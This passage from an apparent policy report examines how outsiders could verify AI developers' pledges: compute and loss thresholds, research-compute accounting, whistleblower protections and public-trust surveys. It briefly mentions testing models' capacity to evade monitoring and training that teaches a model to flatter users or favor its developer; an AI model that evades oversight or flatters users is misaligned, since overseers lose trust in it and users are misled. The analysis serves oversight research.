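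Anthropic has some reason to publicize its low figures, since they make its researchers look efficient. But the disclosure also gave competitors information that developers usually keep secret, and it supported stricter rules. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Sam McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models. McCandlish also said that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June, and that this lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company would be unlikely to invent figures that could lead to more regulation of its own models, though no outsider has reported checking them.

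The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the news bad for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because a dangerous model might not need one. The commenter Vladimir_Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov had previously guessed about 3 × 10^26 for an earlier series of Claude models, and revised that guess sharply downward after the announcement. Outsiders who follow these matters closely evidently could not measure even the size of a run.

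A pledge to stay below a fixed number of training operations restricts a developer less each year, because algorithms become more efficient. Suppose a developer promises to stay below 10^26 operations and then makes its algorithms three times as efficient. It can now train a model that would once have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, and a verifier with perfect records will correctly report that it kept its promise. A developer that cut its use of computing power by 90% would still almost certainly slow down, but meeting a limit that doesn't require slowing down is weak evidence of restraint.

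### Limits on what a model can do

Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, who wants developers to use a measure of the pretrained model itself. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before post-training. For a text of N tokens, it is

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

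Loss captures improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A verifier could measure a committed model's loss on a secret text without repeating any of the training.

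However, different companies' figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Measuring loss per character of a shared text would largely solve this. Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. That trick would be easy to spot, but they expect subtler ones, so competent auditors would have to read the training code and data.

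A model can also improve a lot after pretraining. Kaplan's figures show almost the same pretraining loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but the three scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3. The two companies measured loss on different data, and the index's test settings varied, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Kaplan warns that a limit covering only pretraining could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would prefer to combine tests of the finished model's abilities and its capacity to evade monitoring with a measure of the share of AI research done by AI.

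Larsen and colleagues favor a limit on loss, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, and could use them all at once when it ended or when they chose to break it. A verifier who watched only for large training runs would miss these discoveries.

Restricting the computing power available for experiments would address the problem more directly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

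labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, halving research computing power while keeping labor the same slows progress by about 27%. Tadepalli also argues that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%, because the company would have given its more productive researchers more computing power.

To check such a pledge, a verifier must know how the company divides its chips among research, large training runs and customers. Anthropic has begun to publish such a breakdown, and says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators in its offices monitor these figures. The evaluators would need to check that nobody had logged experiments as work for customers, for instance by comparing the logs with the tokens billed to customers.

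None of these alternatives removes the need for compute accounting. A promise that no model will exceed a certain loss or ability also covers models the developer has not shown anyone, but a verifier can test only the models they know about.

### Reading a goal from a verified record

If all these methods worked, a verifier would know which data and program produced a model, how many operations the training took, and that the developer had trained nothing else of that size. This would help the verifier search for hidden aims, because the developer could no longer remove incriminating examples from the data before handing it over.

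The verifier would still have to work out what the developer was trying to achieve. If the record contains 20,000 conversations in which the model recommends the developer's own product, their purpose might be to teach it how the product works or to make it favor the company. A rule that rewards answers users like may be an honest attempt to make the model helpful and still teach it to flatter them. Experts can compare the scoring rules with the published specification, look at how the company treats rival products, and train small models on the disputed data to see its effects. They may still disagree, and most of the public could not judge who was right.

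Some records would be much harder to dispute. If a developer publicly forbids its model to favor the company but instructs graders to reward such favoritism, the instructions contradict the public rule. The developer could not later dismiss the instructions as an abandoned draft, because the verified record would show that it used them.

Outsiders can infer even less about a developer's intentions from the number of operations in a training run. A developer may keep a run small because it is cautious, because it is short of chips, or because its new algorithms need fewer operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats choosing technical rules that would serve a policy goal as a separate, unsolved problem.

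### From rival states to a doubting public

Researchers designed most of these methods for governments that expect each other to cheat, such as those of the United States and China. Each government would bring its own engineers and machines, so neither would have to rely on an intermediary. Ordinary citizens can't do this, so they would have to rely on one. To protect secrets, a trusted cluster might also release only "pass" or "fail". A government whose own staff ran the test can largely trust that result, but a citizen who suspects that the developer has captured the verifier has little reason to.

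Checking a company is easier than checking a state in some respects. A government can order a company to admit inspectors. A company also usually has less control than a state over its chip suppliers, cloud providers and power company, so their records are harder for it to falsify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists verification against such weaker opponents as a priority for further research.

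A developer could publish the hashes of its checkpoints during training, so that anyone could later confirm that it had not replaced them. After the developer had committed to its records, a public lottery could select which segments of training to re-run, and the developer's critics could nominate some of the people who re-run them. Outsiders can also estimate the size of a data center from satellite images and supplier information, which gives them a rough check on how many chips the developer has declared, though not on what it used them for.

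## Whistleblower channels and what silence shows

The staff who run a developer's chips know what the chips were used for, and often why. A few also read the messages in which executives discuss a pledge before announcing it. If those messages contradict the announcement, the people who received them may be the only witnesses to what the company intended. Auditors can interview staff and ask for minutes, but a private remark that a promised safety review is just for show will reach outsiders only if someone who heard it passes it on.

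### How a report travels, and where it can stop

Suppose a company plans to announce next week that it is promising a pause. An engineer sees a message in which an executive says the company will drop the pause as soon as it becomes expensive.

The engineer can start inside the company, with a manager or a hotline. California's *SB 53* requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous reporting channel and to update those who use it each month on what the company has done about their report. But the investigators work for the company, and they may close the case. If only six people received the message, the company could also probably guess who reported it.

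A regulator can demand documents that the engineer never saw, so it has the best chance of confirming the engineer's account. But it may lack the expertise to judge the report, or may decide that nobody broke a law. California exempts such reports from public-records requests, so the public could hear nothing even if the attorney general took the matter seriously.

A lawyer can work out which disclosures are safe. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't cover disclosures about dangers that break no law.

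Going to a journalist is the most direct way to reach the public, and usually the least protected. An editor will want a second source or a document, and copying a document may breach the engineer's contract and leave a trace in the company's logs. Many reports probably go unpublished because the only person who could confirm them is afraid to.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the letter of 2024

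In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing.

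Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Days later, Vox published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity, some signed by Altman. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but without the documents outsiders would have had only his word. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

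In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raised concerns about risks, to set up anonymous channels for reporting to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after those channels had failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

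OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. It did not accept the request in the letter to protect people who go public. In a policy published later that year, it invited staff to raise concerns internally and recognized their right to go to government agencies.

### Who may report what, and to whom

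| Rule | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for developers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
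| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Violations of law, including those rules | Government agencies, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and others with a work connection | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public under certain conditions | Applies to the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |
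| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of federal law, connected with AI | A superior or colleague with power to act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Bill before the US Congress |

California sets a high bar for reports of danger. The definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) requires a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The second row of the table may matter more for stated intentions. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework, so any employee who reports the breach is protected. A plan to break the framework later is harder to fit under this protection, unless it makes the company's current statements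 materially misleading.

Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information they report, and that companies may not use contracts or policies to prevent a protected report. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, lists dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, harassment and undesirable assignments as forms of retaliation.

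Contractors were dropped from the law before it passed, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* adds that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap for anyone who wants to check training goals, because the contractors developers hire to score models' answers see the scoring instructions. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also find the protections inadequate as written, but think the state could improve them considerably through its interpretation of the law.

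The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports, with documents, from people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models. Anyone else has to use a separate complaints form, which is not anonymous. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation. Before then, they had to rely mainly on confidentiality. The directive can also protect them for going public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher in San Francisco who is fired for reporting to the AI Office has little prospect of getting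 their job back through a European court.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill, which 22 groups endorsed. A year later it had not left committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial tracker last updated on June 5, 2026. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another draft from the same month that includes whistleblower protections but also a three-year restriction on state AI laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) noted in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in early December would all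 leave stronger state laws in place.

Grassley's bill would let a worker warn the government about a serious danger without first identifying a broken law. A worker who suffered retaliation would have to show only that the report contributed to it, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, support the bill but list several gaps:

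- An employee who reports a danger must also show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it, and the bill does not define that phrase. A company could point to almost any response in its defense.
- It does not protect reports about violations of state AI laws, although the states have moved faster than Congress.
- It does not clearly cover unvested equity, which can be a large part of a senior researcher's pay, or protect employees whose visas depend on the employer.
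- Companies could not enforce a secrecy agreement against a protected report, but the bill does not forbid them to write agreements that discourage one. An employee may obey an unenforceable clause for years.
- It does not protect public disclosure, even after every other channel has failed.

Whistleblower protections probably don't cover outside evaluators either. Staff of a group such as METR may see that a developer published only its favorable results, but many of them are neither employees nor contractors of that developer. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

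Employees of a listed company can also use an older route, federal securities law, which protects them when they report suspected shareholder fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public, a knowingly false statement to its investors about safety could fall under these rules, though probably not if investors consider it unimportant.

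**Company policies** add some protection where the law provides none. The second version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from October 2024, let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it. It also ruled out non-disparagement terms that could keep current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Three months earlier, Anthropic had admitted using such terms in some severance agreements and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute found that, of the developers it graded, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. An employee can cite such a policy in a dispute, but the company wrote it, interprets it and can usually change it.

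### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed the White House accord, in which companies promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

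The researchers disputed the accusation in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and said OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. He considered talking to METR his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable to people, and said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) relays her account.

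OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not give more specific reasons, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to fire people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons for not describing the leaked material. But it could also call an unwelcome conversation a leak. Koch, who helps whistleblowers for a living, sees the case as retaliation, but the messages are the strongest evidence. A neutral arbitrator who compared what Korbak sent METR with his instructions could probably settle much of his part of the dispute.

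Whistleblower law might not help even if the researchers' account is accurate, because neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill lists private evaluators among the recipients of a protected report. Under the federal bill, at least, an employee could have more protection for telling a member of Congress about a danger than for telling the evaluator the company invited to look for it.

The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. That could happen whatever OpenAI's motive was, because colleagues deciding whether to speak up know only what they have heard. Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the decision had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating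 against a male employee, which she denies.

### What silence is worth

People who trust a developer sometimes argue that if it were lying, somebody would have said so. The strength of that argument depends on how many people would know and how likely each would be to speak. If n people know of a breach and each would independently report it with probability p, the chance that none of them does is

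(1 − p)^n

If 50 people know of a breach and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the probability that nobody reports it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If each has a 10% chance, that probability falls to about 0.5%, and silence would be strong evidence that there was no breach.

The same things tend to keep all 50 people quiet, whereas the formula assumes that each person decides independently. They signed the same secrecy agreement, have their savings in the same shares, and saw what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company is open, in which case each person would report with probability 20%, and a 50% chance that everyone is too frightened to speak. The average probability of reporting is still 10%, but the chance that nobody reports is about 50% instead of 0.5%.

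The table shows how much silence should raise a listener's confidence that no breach has occurred, starting from 20% and assuming that nobody makes a false report.

| Who knows, and how likely they are to report | Chance of silence despite a breach | Likelihood ratio for no breach | Belief that there is no breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people, 2% each, independently | 36% | 2.7 | 41% |
| 50 people, 10% each, independently | 0.5% | 194 | 98% |
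| 50 people, who are either all frightened or each 20% likely | 50% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 3 executives, 10% each, independently | 73% | 1.4 | 26% |

Adding more witnesses hardly changes the third row. If 5,000 people knew, the chance of silence would still be 50%, because a frightened workforce stays quiet however large it is. The last row is closer to the case of an undisclosed intention, because perhaps only three people know that the company never meant to keep a promise, while thousands of engineers might notice a secret training run.

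A lack of public reports is also weaker evidence than a lack of reports to a regulator, because regulators may have received reports that the public has not heard about. California will narrow this gap a little from 2027, when its attorney general must begin publishing an anonymized annual summary of the reports that SB 53 protects.

Employees' silence is reassuring only if outsiders have evidence that speaking up is safe. This could include former employees who criticized the company and kept their equity, published exit agreements, and figures on how many internal reports the company received and what it did about them. If a company of several thousand people reports no complaints in a year, its employees more likely distrust the hotline than have nothing to report.

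An outside body could also survey every employee instead of waiting for volunteers. In a randomized-response survey, each employee privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a six whatever the truth, and otherwise says honestly whether they know of a breach. Nobody can treat a single "yes" as an accusation. Among 300 employees, about 50 would say "yes" if none knew of a breach, and about 92 if 50 of them did. Frightened employees would have less reason to lie, though some still might.

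### Tips and retaliation in other industries

*Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases, each the largest fraud that a member of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners had recently investigated. Tips exposed 43% of them, and about half of the tips came from employees. External audits exposed only 3%. However, most of these cases involved people stealing from their own employer, and employers usually want such theft reported.

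*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds by large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases and auditors 10%. Of the employees who went public under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed as a result. That figure relies on the employees' own accounts and leaves out those who stayed anonymous, who may have fared better.

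Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where informants can collect part of what the government recovers from fraud against public programs, employees exposed 41% of the frauds. In industries without comparable rewards, they exposed 14%. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference. The double back pay in Grassley's bill is a different kind of incentive because it would go only to whistleblowers who suffered retaliation.

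Both studies cover only detected frauds. Nobody knows how many others stayed hidden because everyone who knew about them kept quiet, so the 17% can't be used as the chance that an AI employee would report a lie.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined the records of a large hotline provider and found that companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines and lawsuits, since well-run companies may also encourage people to speak up. Either way, the finding is a reason not to treat a quiet hotline as a good sign.

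The wording of a law can defeat its purpose. Congress protected whistleblowers at listed companies in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress closed that gap in 2010. SB 53's omission of contractors could cause a similar problem.

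### When the accuser is wrong

An employee can misread a message, see only part of a decision, or mistake a scientific disagreement for a cover-up. Some employees have other motives, such as a grievance, a competing job offer or a hope of reward. If each of a company's 5,000 employees had a 0.1% chance of making a mistaken accusation in a given year, there would be a 99% chance of at least one. The fact that someone has accused a large developer is therefore weak evidence against it. Accusations from several people who had not conferred would be much stronger evidence.

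A self-interested accuser can still be right, so investigators should look for the evidence that would exist if the accusation were true. "Management doesn't care about safety" is hard to check this way, but "On March 3 the vice president told four of us to leave the failed test out of the report" gives investigators a date, a document and four people to ask. If the developer has published hashes of its records, investigators can also confirm that nobody has changed the records since.

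Trade secrets make corroboration harder. The proof of a broken pledge may be in a file that also describes a new training method, and a developer has a legitimate reason to keep that file from rivals. A regulator or court can read the whole file and publish only the relevant lines, but then the public again depends on an intermediary. Employees can reduce the problem by disclosing only what they need to support the accusation, as Balesni says he tried to do with the material he shared.

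### Why a document can outweigh a certificate

In 1994, a paralegal's copies of internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson reached newspapers and a university researcher. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel wrote that "we are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Weeks before the papers became public, the heads of the major tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Readers could see the contradiction without knowing chemistry or trusting an auditor.

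A certificate is only as trustworthy as its issuer, and a captured checker would issue one too. A damaging internal document requires less trust, because its author had no reason to invent something against the company's interest and did not expect outsiders to read it. A single message between executives might also reveal whether they mean to keep a promise, while an auditor's statement that the company has adequate procedures for keeping it is little evidence either way.

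Documents can also mislead the public. Someone with access to a million messages can probably find a cynical joke or an angry draft at any company, sincere or not, and publish it without the reply that rejected it. A signed decision that staff then carried out is much better evidence than a remark. AI has also made convincing forgeries easy to produce. Many mail servers add a cryptographic signature to each email, which lets an expert confirm that nobody has altered a leaked copy, but a screenshot of a chat has no such signature.

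A developer that considers a leak misleading could let a neutral reader see the whole message thread and report whether the missing messages change the meaning of the leaked ones. If the developer refuses, it may just be protecting secrets, but the public will have only the leaked messages to judge it by.

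## What surveys and experiments show about public trust

People's trust in a company doesn't always match how trustworthy it is. In her 2013 talk *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejected the common aim of increasing public trust, because trusting the untrustworthy does harm. She wants people to trust those who are honest, competent and reliable, and no one else. By this standard, widespread distrust of AI developers is not a problem in itself, because it may be justified.

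Policymakers often pursue trust and trustworthiness together. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* describes advice to the British government to make AI systems worthy of trust through safety testing and regulation, and to run a national outreach program to improve attitudes to AI. The outreach could improve attitudes even if the testing went badly, and O'Neill would count that as a harm.

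O'Neill also doubts that transparency is enough. In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her BBC Reith Lectures, she argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that publishing masses of material doesn't help people who can't assess it. In the 2013 talk she recommended that institutions make themselves vulnerable to the people whose trust they want, and gave the example of a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. An AI developer that agrees to a penalty for breaking a pledge makes itself vulnerable in much the same way.

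A good check should raise trust more in developers that deserve it than in those that don't. A badge fails this test if deceptive developers can get it as easily as honest ones. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) found that websites with a well-known privacy seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. The seal was fairly easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it.

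### Distrust by party and country

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 45% of American adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% answered "not so much", and only 3% had a lot. The question covered AI leaders as a group, so the results don't show whether people trust some companies more than others.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted from February 17 to 23. About six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

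| Share who are not confident | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the government will regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the reversal. If so, different people would trust a federal certificate of an AI developer's honesty each time the presidency changed parties. Distrust of companies has also begun to differ by party. In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in them, whereas two years earlier there was no meaningful difference.

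Neither major American party is widely trusted to handle AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from September 24 to 28 with a margin of error of 2.9 points. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. In the same poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

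In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found that even trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party, although AI itself is not a polarized issue.

According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. A government inspector's approval might therefore reassure most people in Singapore but few in the United States, even if the inspections were identical.

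*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a survey of 1,928 British adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that favors stronger regulation. Of the respondents, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's, and 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

### Wanting a test and believing its result

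Support for outside testing is much higher than trust in any one institution. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) and *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), which describes a 2025 Gallup survey, both report questions about who should examine AI systems. *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (The Hill, 2026) covers a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.

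| Source | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Should independent evaluators have to review the most powerful systems before deployment? | 89% support, 11% oppose |
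| The Hill | Republican voters, May 2026 | Should testing be mandatory, voluntary or neither? | 71% mandatory, 17% voluntary, 12% neither |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Who should test AI systems before release? (More than one answer possible) | 72% independent experts, 48% government, 37% each company |
| Parker | 1,928 UK adults, late 2025 | Is it important that AI is regulated independently? | 89% say yes |

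Many people who distrust AI developers want someone to check them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders and 86% supported independent standards, so at least 60% held both views. Support for outside review differed little by party. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports it at 91% among Democrats and 87% among Republicans.

None of this shows that people would believe a favorable result. The pollsters described the evaluators as independent, and respondents only had to say whether they liked the idea. With a real audit, people would have to decide whether the evaluator was independent, perhaps after reading that it had accepted free tokens or worked in the developer's offices. Some people may support testing because they expect it to expose the company. They would believe an unfavorable result, but a favorable one might only convince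 them that the company had captured the tester. As the earlier calculation showed, a pass is weak evidence to someone who thinks capture is likely.

The consensus disappears when pollsters name the possible judges. Verasight asked the same 1,690 people whom they trusted more to determine whether a disputed Anthropic model was safe. Thirty percent chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. At least 45% of the sample must therefore have supported independent review but felt they didn't know enough to say whom they trusted in an actual case. Verasight did not offer an independent evaluator as an answer, so the poll doesn't show how many people would have chosen one.

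*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. In it, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", ahead of partnerships between countries or between government and business. Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as having no opinion. It could equally come from people who had considered all the options and trusted none of them, which would be a much bigger problem for anyone designing an audit.

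### Labels, and who paid for the test

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues ran an experiment with 302 people chosen to match the census. A label indicating that an AI system had passed an audit increased both trust in the system and willingness to use it. The effect was larger when the AI made high-stakes decisions.

*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer et al., 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among participants who already trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits the idea that a seal passes on existing trust in its issuer and creates little new trust. A developer could not expect to gain much trust from the seal of an auditor such as METR, which few people outside the field have heard of.

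Who pays for a test also affects whether people believe it. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no funder. Doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high with company funding as with NIH funding (an odds ratio of 0.52). If 50% of doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, that ratio implies about 34% would after an identical trial funded by a drug company.

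Rigor had a larger effect, with the odds about three times as high for a highly rigorous trial as for a moderately rigorous one. But doctors can read a methods section, while most people can't assess an evaluation of an AI model that way and would have to rely more on who ran it and who paid for it. It is reasonable to consider funding, but the doctors discounted company-funded trials even when they were sound, and some of that distrust was probably misplaced.

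### When admitting a flaw helps

Whether people respect a developer's honesty when it publishes its failures seems to depend on what they would otherwise have heard.

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested open and vague vaccine messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. People who read clear information about a vaccine's drawbacks became less willing to take it, but trusted the health authorities more than people who read vague reassurances. The vague reassurances did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and they increased belief in conspiracy theories. An AI developer that openly reports a failed safety test might likewise lose customers for the product but make its next report more credible.

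Admitting uncertainty appears to reduce trust only slightly if the admission is precise. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around an estimate slightly reduced trust in the number and its source, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up came with a numerical range, the format that reduced trust less.

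Disclosure can also reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI for their work were trusted less than people who said nothing. In three of the settings, including a professor's grading and an investment firm's advertisement, trust fell by 16% to 20%. It fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. An honest firm may therefore lose trust that a secretive rival keeps until it is caught. Inspections and whistleblowers make silence riskier, so they should make honesty relatively more attractive.

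Explaining a decision can help preserve trust among people who have reason to be suspicious, but too much detail can undo the benefit. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested three amounts of explanation with 103 students whose work other students had graded. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading system less, unless the grade came with an explanation of how an algorithm had adjusted it. The benefit disappeared when they also saw the raw scores behind the adjustment, which gave them new grounds for complaint. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three conditions. The sample is small, but the disappointed students resemble a skeptical public more than the satisfied students do.

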